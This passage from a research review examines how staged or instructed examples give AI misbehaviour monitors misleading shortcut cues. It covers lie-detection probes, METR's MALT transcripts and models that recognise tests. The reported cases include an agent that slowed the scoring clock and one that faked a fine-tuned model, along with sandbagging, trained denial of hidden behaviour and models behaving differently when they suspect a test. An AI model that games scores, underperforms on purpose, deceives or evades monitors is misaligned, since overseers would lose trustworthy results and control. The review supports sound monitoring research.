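| Spontaneous | DolusChat's original answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
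| Instructed | Either | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

At the threshold in use, the probes flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the 8B model and 2% on the 70B model. These low rates were not apparent from the overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, because AUROC is an average over the bad cases and a small group has little influence on it. If a probe scored 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.54 on spontaneous ones, and 9% of the lies were spontaneous, its overall AUROC would still be 0.96.

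The researchers do not regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle, misleading by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one example, a logistics system has to tell a religious leader how safe his donation shipments are, after an audit found that explosives disguised as religious artefacts had passed its checkpoint. The "deceptive" answer admits this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so the probe's score of 0.09 for both is hard to count as a missed lie.

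Mistaken labels affect the spontaneous class more because real lies are rare there. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without an instruction to deceive and lies in 40 answers. A judge that is right 95% of the time would label 38 of the lies as deceptive, along with 48 honest answers, so more than half of the 86 "spontaneous lies" would be honest. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.72 on this class, because it could do no better than chance on the mislabelled answers. But it would still flag the 38 real lies, or 44% of the class, whereas these probes flagged 9% and 2%, so errors at that rate can't explain the whole result.

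Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not train a probe on spontaneous lies alone, so their results do not show how well any probe could have detected them. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, and a smaller GPT model judged which of the spontaneous responses were deceptive.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
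|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Training on instructed lies lowered AUROC on spontaneous lies by about 0.06, whereas training on spontaneous lies barely lowered AUROC on instructed ones. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because a probe trained on instructed lies can use traces of the instruction, which spontaneous lies lack. A probe trained on spontaneous lies has no such traces to learn from. Luikham similarly suggests that taking labels from a judge instead of from the prompt may have made the probe less dependent on features of the setting. Spontaneous lies may also be harder examples and therefore better training material.

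Performance fell much more when the probe had to name the kind of lie. After training on instructed examples, it mostly answered "honest". It labelled 99.5% of honest responses correctly, but recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. After training on spontaneous examples, it recognised 92.5% of the fabrications and 77.1% of the omissions.

The spontaneous lies in Luikham's study were easier to detect than the lies in DolusChat, perhaps because a filtering step removed unclear cases. The score of 0.918 is also the best result from several token positions for training and testing, so it is probably a little high. The scenarios gave the model a motive to deceive, so Kirch and colleagues would call these responses incentivised. Nobody knows how well a probe trained on either kind of lie would detect lies told without such a motive in the prompt.

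### Lies that come from training

The most worrying lies might come from a goal that a model acquired in training, not from anything in its prompt. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, imitated this by training 13 "model organisms", which are deliberately flawed models, to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

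Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on word probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested from the same base models. On lies that models had been trained to tell, these three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.65, while a language model that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82.

But the researchers had accepted only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, because they needed evidence that the model was lying and not repeating what it had learned. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours a monitor that reads the reasoning. Their model organisms are also staged, since Claude wrote the training questions and GPT-5.5 edited the answers. The results show that detectors that catch prompted lies may miss lies of another origin, but they don't show how well these detectors would find lies that no researcher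 had planned.

### The contents of MALT

METR collected 10,919 agent transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most of the misbehaviour either resembles sandbagging or is reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

| Kind of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous reward hacking | 103 |
| Spontaneously giving up with resources left | 32 |
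| Spontaneous reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Other spontaneous behaviour, such as hardcoded answers | 34 |
| Instructed sandbagging, sabotage or refusal | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, unchecked | 8,229 |

(Some transcripts have more than one label, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total.)

In one spontaneous case, an agent had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. It skipped the training and linked to the original model as if it were the result. In another, an agent slowed the clock that the scoring program would read, so its code appeared to run a thousand times faster.

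METR estimates that 6% of the unchecked transcripts, or about 490, have the wrong label. That is nearly five times the number of spontaneous reward hacks. METR therefore used only the checked transcripts to test its monitors, but a monitor trained on the full set would learn to treat some misbehaviour as benign.

MALT contains hardly any behaviour in both staged and spontaneous form, so it can't show whether staged examples are good substitutes for spontaneous ones. METR searched for spontaneous sandbagging and found none of the severe kinds. It also tried to produce more reward hacking by instructing agents to do it, but this did not work well. Comparing spontaneous reward hacking with instructed sandbagging can't isolate the effect of instruction, because the behaviours themselves also differ.

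### Removing the instruction from the reasoning

The system prompts told the instructed agents to avoid getting caught through their code or output, but the agents often wrote in their private reasoning that they were "supposed to" sabotage the task, or that the user had told them to. A monitor could have learned to look for these remarks.

METR had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite all the reasoning traces, including those from uninstructed runs. In one passage, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and the rest stayed the same.

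Editing only the instructed runs would have replaced one cue with another. Suppose the editor also straightens curly quotation marks, and 40% of traces contain some. If it processed only the bad transcripts, curly quotation marks would appear in 40% of the benign transcripts and none of the bad ones. A monitor that flagged every transcript without them would have 100% recall and a 60% false positive rate, even though it used no evidence of sabotage. Several such edits together could separate the classes almost perfectly. When every trace goes through the same editor, its edits affect both classes and these differences disappear.

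METR used the same editing procedure for all runs, but it told the editor to return a trace unchanged if it found no mention of an instruction, so nearly all the substantive changes are in the instructed runs. The phrase "I want to sabotage" may be more common in these transcripts than it would be in the reasoning of an agent that had decided on sabotage on its own. METR checked 100 runs and found no incorrect edits, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

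Other traces of the instructions remain. In one of METR's examples, the agent checks in turn whether its task concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or advanced AI research. This looks like a checklist from a system prompt, and the editor had no reason to remove it. METR also used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for all the instructed sandbagging, because it followed such instructions more consistently than the alternatives and its raw reasoning was available. A monitor trained on MALT could therefore learn to recognise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing. It could also learn to detect only whether a transcript includes a reasoning trace, since just 4,426 of the 10,919 do.

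METR's own monitors are less likely to use these cues, because they are prompted language models that were never given the labels. Two experiments support this. Telling the monitors which model the agent was did not change how well they detected sandbagging. METR also tested four altered versions of the reasoning traces, including ones that were vaguer, mixed in other languages or added digressions, and the monitors' performance hardly changed. The monitors apparently do not depend much on the style of the reasoning, although a blunt statement of intent to sabotage would survive most of these changes.

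### How METR found the spontaneous cases

METR looked for reward hacking in existing runs by investigating unusual scores, having a model classify transcripts, and searching for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch". People then checked every case, which could remove false alarms but not add cases that these methods had missed.

A keyword search makes the keywords more common among the bad examples than they are in real misbehaviour, which can make a monitor look better than it is even when every example is real. Suppose that agents cheat in 200 runs and use a keyword in half of them. If the search finds 90 of the 100 runs with a keyword and 20 of the 100 without, 82% of the 110 cases in the dataset will contain a keyword. A monitor that catches 95% of the cases with a keyword and 50% of the others would have a recall of 87% on the dataset, but only 72.5% on all 200 runs.

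The other search methods have biases too. Searching for unusual scores tends to find cheating that worked, and searching with a model favours monitors similar to that model. Production logs have the same gap wherever developers know only the cases that a person or an automated check flagged. Adding benign runs that contain the same keywords would partly help a monitor trained on MALT, but it would not recover the missing cases.

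### What a high score on MALT shows

The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, which METR thought its staff could handle during an evaluation, recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. With about 100 reward-hacking cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% recall is roughly 79% to 92%.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, but made them worse at detecting sandbagging. METR suggests that reward hacking has to appear in the agent's code or other output, while some sandbagging appears only in its reasoning. This resembles the distinction that Kirch and colleagues draw between behaviour visible in the text and behaviour defined by intent. The sandbagging results therefore depend more on the reasoning, which is the part of the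 transcript that instruction and editing have altered. However, few reward-hacking runs have visible reasoning, so the result for reward hacking is uncertain.

The monitors also missed obvious cases. One of them, o4-mini, gave the agent that had slowed down the clock a suspicion score of zero and praised its legitimate optimisations. Removing shortcuts from the dataset would not fix a monitor's failure to notice this kind of evidence.

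Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found MALT relatively difficult in *RH-Detect*, which tested language models as monitors on examples from six reward-hacking datasets. For the four strongest monitors with results on every dataset, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, another collection of agent transcripts, than on the rest, and recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the tasks, length, tools, labelling and kinds of misbehaviour change along with the way the cases arose, so the gap may not mean that spontaneous misbehaviour is harder to detect. Only 419 of their 5,021 test items came from MALT, and their scheme also includes MALT's sabotage runs, which are mostly staged.

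METR considers strong performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. MALT's spontaneous examples are few and lack variety, and its instructed ones are often obvious, so an agent better at hiding its intentions could get past monitors that do well on it. Some sandbagging may leave no sign in a single transcript, because an agent imitating a weaker model looks like one. Finding it might require comparing the agent's results across many tasks. METR also warns against using the number of cases to estimate how often agents misbehave, since the choice of tasks and the search methods determined which runs it examined.

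## How well models tell test environments from production

METR removed mentions of instructions from its agents' reasoning, but a staged environment can contain other signs that it is a test, such as unusually tidy code or tool results that contradict each other. Language models can often use these signs to distinguish a test from real use. Storf and colleagues relied on this ability when they had a model judge the realism of their STRIDE transcripts.

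If signs of a test environment appear only in the bad transcripts, the monitor can use them as a shortcut. Making those signs equally common in good and bad transcripts removes the shortcut, but the agent may notice them during the run and behave differently than it would in production. The labels would still be correct, but the monitor's score would only measure how well it catches an agent that suspects a test.

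Even when every staged run contains the same signs of a test, the agent's reaction to them can become a shortcut feature. Suppose a developer stages 1,000 runs in the same environment, and in half of them the agent writes that the task looks like a test. If the agent misbehaves in 10% of those runs and in 30% of the others, 50 bad runs contain the remark and 150 don't. A detector that flags every run without the remark then has 75% recall and a 44% false positive rate. In production, where the agent would rarely make the remark, this detector would flag nearly every run.

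Several studies from 2026 measured how well models recognise tests, and some also looked at whether the models then behave differently. None measured whether a monitor relies on the features that distinguish tests from production.

### Judging realism in pairs

Petri is an automated auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt and tool definitions, plays the user, and invents the results of the target's tool calls, including any code that the target reads. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how realistic the resulting transcripts look. They showed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one audit transcript t and one real transcript dᵢ at a time and asked it which was more likely to come from a real user. The realism win rate is the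 share of the N comparisons in which the judge picked the audit:

W(t) = (1/N) Σ 1[judge ranks t as more realistic than dᵢ]

The rate is 50% if the judge can't tell test transcripts from real ones, and 0% if it always can. When the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts one at a time, it sometimes declared with high confidence that real coding sessions were tests. Comparing transcripts in pairs avoids this problem.

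The main experiment used five scenarios with ten audits each. The target had to fix a bug, and the user asked it not to modify the tests, but the test for the fix also contained a condition that no code could satisfy. Modifying the tests counted as reward hacking. Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and the target. The real transcripts were 25 of the first author's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

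Kissane and colleagues then gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and tools to search and copy them. One codebase contained a real bug in the Matplotlib plotting package that closely matched one of the scenarios. With these resources, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The researchers also analysed the judge's reasons for one audit instruction. With the library, the judge cited "too clean" transcripts much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger environment is harder for the auditor to track.

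Real materials helped less when the task itself looked suspicious. In another scenario, the target learns that a new model is about to replace it, and it can edit the shutdown script. The researchers compared these audits with a mix of real coding sessions and chats, and the win rate was near 0% even with the library. More detailed instructions for the auditor raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to those instructions raised it to 19.3%.

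Part of the difficulty is a bias in the judge. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro did so less. A judge with this bias would rate the bad transcripts in a monitor's test set as less realistic than the benign ones even if all of them were real. Lower realism scores for the bad transcripts therefore do not prove that the data contains a shortcut, and a developer who discards low-scoring transcripts may discard genuine misbehaviour.

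The judge can also rely on shortcuts. Kissane and colleagues abandoned a version of the test in which they hid one audit among many real chats and the judge's response mentioned that the audit was much longer than the rest. Real conversations can be long too, so the researchers suspected that the judge was picking the odd one out. Comparing pairs should make this harder. But one person produced all the real coding sessions, so the judge may still have relied on some habit of that person's rather than a sign of real use.

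### Realism and the rate of reward hacking

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the older Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking increased slightly, with wide error bars.

This is only weak evidence that the tells don't affect behaviour. With 50 audits per condition, a real change of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The judge still identified the improved audits in about two-thirds of comparisons, so the target may have had enough tells to recognise a test in both conditions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. The measured rate also depends on the auditor, which was instructed to rephrase its request if the target asked about the impossible test, and to stop once the target had hacked.

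The researchers did not test monitors on these audits. A first test could be to run the same monitor on the audits made with and without the library and compare its recall and false positive rate. If either changed, the monitor would be responding to something about the environment.

### Continuing real conversations

OpenAI researchers avoid most of the staging by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called Deployment Simulation:

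1. They draw random user messages from recent production traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. A model that OpenAI has not yet released writes the next response.
3. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After the release, the same graders measure the actual rates in production.

The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

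To find out whether simulated conversations look like tests, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from production or a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had produced during the conversations and tests for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story.

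| Records of GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

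On two of OpenAI's private tests, the rates in the first column were 98.9% and 99.5%.

These rates partly reflect subject and format. The classifier relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from users informally testing the model or seeking help with school assignments. A model that recognises a test when asked also may not think about it during the task. GPT-5.2 classified every reward-hacking record as a test, but its reasoning in those tests mentioned an alignment test only 1.2% of the time.

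A detector could score well using these tells alone. If a developer took bad transcripts from the scheming tests and benign ones from production, a detector that flagged everything GPT-5.2 classified as a test would have nearly 100% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.97 without checking for misbehaviour. If the bad transcripts came from Deployment Simulation instead, the same detector would have 5.1% recall and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Other tells might still separate the simulated transcripts from real ones, since GPT-5.2 saw each transcript alone, with no real counterpart for comparison.

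### Predicting behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation predicts how a new model will behave. In 13 cases, the production rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). An existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), close to chance. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 67% to 99% for Deployment Simulation and 29% to 77% for Challenging Prompts.

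Both methods use real prompts. OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts from production because they had led earlier models to misbehave, whereas Deployment Simulation takes a random sample. Even real prompts can be a poor guide to deployment if they were selected by outcome, because they can miss changes in the rest of the traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, extremist content in production rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 responses. Neither model produced any on the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change.

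Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

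To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The conversations then matched production, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect copy of the production environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the production system, and they have since addressed it. GPT-5.2 had classified its simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones. If the same is true of GPT-5.4, an environment can change a model's behaviour without looking like a test to the model.

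### Simulated tools for coding agents

Simulating a coding agent is harder, because its next steps depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

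A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a session and two continuations of it, one real and one simulated. At first, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the model that simulated the tool results could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

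A rate near 50% means that this judge could not tell the difference, but a better judge might. The researchers improved the prompts of the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator was tuned against this particular judge. Kissane and colleagues found that judges differ widely in how well they detect tests. Their 32.8% cannot be compared with the 49.5%, because the two Codex continuations shared a real task and history, whereas the auditor had staged its sessions from the first message.

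### Text inserted into a model's history

In Deployment Simulation, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Researchers also try to elicit misbehaviour by inserting a history in which an agent has already begun to misbehave and recording what it does next. Such inserted text is called a prefill. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice it.

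Researchers asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or in an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer, then asked it whether anyone had inserted part of its text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that someone had inserted text it had written itself. It returned to its usual answer 48.6% of the time when the insertion was in its reasoning.

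A stable preference can lead a model back to its usual answer even if it doesn't notice the insertion. The experiments support this explanation, since how often the model returned to its own answer depended heavily on whether the inserted text argued against its preference, while an unfamiliar style mainly affected how often it detected the insertion.

In longer agent transcripts, models judged authorship partly by irrelevant features. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them substantially changed its answers.

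Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of the transcripts where the inserted text described serious misbehaviour. The researchers had no comparable transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own misbehaviour. The model may have been reacting to the content instead of recognising another author.

Most of these results also depend on asking the model directly. In a more controlled test with 2,772 items, Wang and colleagues measured how well models could tell original replies from replacements in the same conversations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80. When models were only asked to continue the conversations, their output almost never mentioned the replacement. In one exception, Opus 4.5 wrote that earlier replies "are not things I would actually say". If a test set used replacements only in its bad transcripts,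 remarks like this would reveal the label.

### Warnings in tests and in production

The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method reduced o3's rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result.

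In December 2026, OpenAI described a difference in the opposite direction, with high-metagaming models respecting warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The figures here come from a press account, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their results in similar situations in anonymised Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

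Results also varied with what a model thought the test was for. In runs where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% where it thought the test was about resisting injected instructions. A warning in a tool result can look much like an injected instruction, so a model that expects an injection test would presumably ignore the warning to pass. However, the guess may not cause the failure, since a badly worded warning could both resemble an injection and be easier to dismiss. The test and production cases were also only roughly matched, so harder test cases may explain part of the gap.

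The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in production. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool results can reveal a simulation even when it is based on real sessions. Developers would therefore have to recheck a test's realism for each new agent they record.

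These test runs would also be risky training data for a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Runs failed 77.2% of the time when the model suspected an injection test, twice the rate when it guessed the purpose correctly. A monitor could learn to flag any mention of injection tests. That would raise its score on similar test runs but probably help much less in production, where the models mention tests far less often.

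## Experiments that add real data

Researchers can try to remove shortcut features from a staged dataset by adding records of ordinary use, which lack the traces that staging leaves. How well this works depends largely on whether the real records include bad cases as well as benign ones.

### How far mixing weakens a cue

In the earlier example, a phrase occurs in 90 of 100 bad test transcripts and 10 of 100 benign ones, but in 30% of both kinds in deployment. If a developer replaces a share r of each class with real transcripts, the frequencies become:

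Bad transcripts with the phrase = 0.9(1 − r) + 0.3r

Benign transcripts with the phrase = 0.1(1 − r) + 0.3r

Gap = 0.8(1 − r)

The real transcripts add the same amount to both classes, so they dilute the cue without cancelling it.

| Real share of each class | Bad with the phrase | Benign with the phrase | Gap | Balanced accuracy of the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
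| 25% | 75% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 36% | 28% | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The gap falls below 0.1 only when more than 87.5% of the data is real. The developer can avoid this problem in a test set by scoring the real transcripts separately. A detector that uses only the phrase should get a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 on them, although the estimate will be imprecise if there are few real transcripts.

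The effect on training is harder to predict. A monitor may ignore a cue that still predicts the label if the data also contain a better one. It may also learn to use the phrase only in transcripts that look staged. It could then work well in deployment but still score too high on staged tests.

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) suggests that a modest share of real data can be enough for an image classifier, in this case one that detects bubbles in images from an automated laboratory. The researchers kept the training set at 2,240 images, varied the synthetic share, and tested only on real images. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% synthetic images and was still at least 99.17% with 50% to 75%. It dropped markedly only when all the training images were synthetic. So 560 real images were enough, although a cue peculiar to the synthetic images would have kept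 three-quarters of its original gap between the classes. But this experiment had two advantages that developers of a deception monitor lack. People can easily see and label a bubble, and the real images included both classes.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports one of the few experiments that add outside data to a monitor's synthetic training set. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and flag high-stakes conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. A request for medical or investment advice can be high-stakes without any misbehaviour, so real examples are easy to find.

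GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words. So they first had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kind of people. In one pair about teachers and students, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible, including in tone, language and style. This controls for several possible cues, but the vocabulary still differs. The message about the plant includes the phrase "irreversible damage", and the one about compost includes a request for "creative approaches".

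GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message, and the researchers dropped messages with a middling score or low confidence. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message and how often each occurs, and removed messages that contained its most predictive words. "Crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. The classifier's accuracy on the training data was 88.9%, but McKenzie and colleagues do not specify whether they measured this before or after removing the messages. If it was after, words alone still predicted most of the labels. Either way, some cues remained, as the researchers report that phrases like "minor wound" sometimes led the probe to misclassify high-stakes situations.

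The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts about mental health. One of the six, a set of tool-use conversations, is synthetic. The main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The researchers consider the probe's rate too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users, but good enough for a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a stronger model.

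A word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic data did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe must use more than vocabulary. But a single word can still change the probe's classification. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency".

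Four of the six datasets had a separate development portion. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the synthetic data, then trained them further on samples from these portions, half of which were high-stakes. As few as 32 samples improved performance significantly, and with more samples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Probes trained on both sources also did better than probes trained only on the development samples. This advantage shrank as the number of development samples grew but remained at 256, so the synthetic data was worth keeping despite its remaining cues.

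### What the improvement could mean

The probes may still rely on words like "emergency" even though they perform better. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained probes on both sources together and included each outside sample five times. With 32 outside samples, the copies make up 160 of about 8,160 training examples, or 2%. By the formula above, that would reduce a gap of 0.80 only to 0.784. Yet the researchers report that this version did only slightly worse than further training on the outside samples, so diluting the cues probably explains little of the gain.

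The probes may instead have learned what high stakes look like in medical reports, which are unlike most of the short messages in the synthetic set. Further training may also have made the probes rely less on the misleading words, since it used only outside samples, where those words may be less predictive of high stakes. Repeating the "emergency" edit on many messages, before and after the further training, would help distinguish these explanations.

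The labels are another reason for caution, because GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets with the same prompt. If it tends to rate texts as high-stakes because they contain "emergency", both sets of labels have that bias, and a probe that relies on the word scores higher on the outside datasets. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of high stakes. They labelled a small sample from each dataset themselves, and agreed with GPT-4o in 86.7% of cases and with one another in 77.6%. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable overall, but a check this small would not reveal a bias that affects only texts with certain words.

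### Real data of the wrong kind

High stakes may also be unusually easy to detect with little data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes on Gemma 3 27B for three targets: high stakes, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. With 80 real training samples from the same sources as the test data, the probes for harmful replies were within 0.02 AUROC of their score at the largest available sample size, and those for high stakes were within 0.06. The instruction probes were still 0.18 short.

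Each target covers several kinds of conversation. For every target, a probe needed only about 7 to 17 samples of one kind, real or generated, to achieve half of its possible improvement on that kind. The targets differed mainly in how well probes trained on one kind worked on the others. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the rest.

| Target | Generated samples | Real samples |
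|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For instruction following, real data from one kind of conversation helped little with the others. Misbehaviour by agents is probably more like instruction following than high stakes, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. Adding logs from a coding agent to a staged dataset may therefore not improve the monitor's performance on an agent that handles email.

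Transfer was better among generated samples for all three targets. One model, given the same basic prompt, produced all the kinds of sample in a generated set, so they may share cues that help a probe transfer between them, as the attacks in LinuxArena's different environments apparently do. But generated conversations may simply be clearer examples, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

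Checkervarty also trained probes on the test distribution itself, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three targets. Instruction probes trained on 590 samples from a general prompt reached only 0.71. The right data can evidently close a large gap, but partly by supplying kinds of conversation that the synthetic set lacked. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how much the synthetic probes relied on shortcuts.

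### When only the benign data is real

Because real misbehaviour is scarce, a developer may have only benign real records to add. Whether a record is real or staged then becomes a cue to its class. Suppose that a sign of staging, such as an unusually tidy file system, occurs in 95% of staged transcripts and 5% of real ones. When all 200 transcripts in the example are staged, the sign is equally common in the benign and bad classes, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The table shows what happens as the developer replaces staged benign transcripts with real benign ones and keeps the same bad ones.

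| Benign transcripts replaced | Gap for the phrase | Gap for the sign of staging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Full replacement weakens the original shortcut but creates a stronger one. A detector that flags every transcript with the sign of staging would have 95% recall on this dataset but only 5% in deployment, where the misbehaviour is real too.

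Collections of existing benchmarks can have the same problem. The largest dataset in Fomin's study has attacks planted in emails, code and tables. Of its 15,000 prompts, 95.3% are malicious, so their format predicts the label almost as well as it would if all of them were malicious. Of the 13 benchmarks in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tests probes for malicious inputs, five contain only malicious prompts and four only benign ones. The researchers score the malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones, so a probe could still tell them apart by which dataset they came from.

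*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Google has put into use, with probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The benign data includes real user traffic with personal details removed, capability tests, and synthetic prompts on unrelated subjects. A probe could separate much of this material from attacks by its subject or origin. But the researchers also trained and tested the probes on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from attacks, and a probe that merely recognised ordinary traffic would do badly on those. The paper investigates new probe designs, an automated search for designs, a combination of probes with a language model, and training from many random starting points. Its main results therefore do not show what the real traffic contributed.

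How closely the benign examples match the attacks may matter more than whether they are real. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares moments when an agent encounters an injected instruction with "clean twins", the same moments in attack-free runs of the same tasks. In applications that also appeared in training, a standard probe flagged a median 80% of the twins, apparently because it had learned what a conversation looks like at the point where attacks usually occur. An improved classifier, also trained on clean examples from those points, flagged 17%. When trained without those examples, the improved classifier still flagged most of the twins, so the examples caused the drop. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less.

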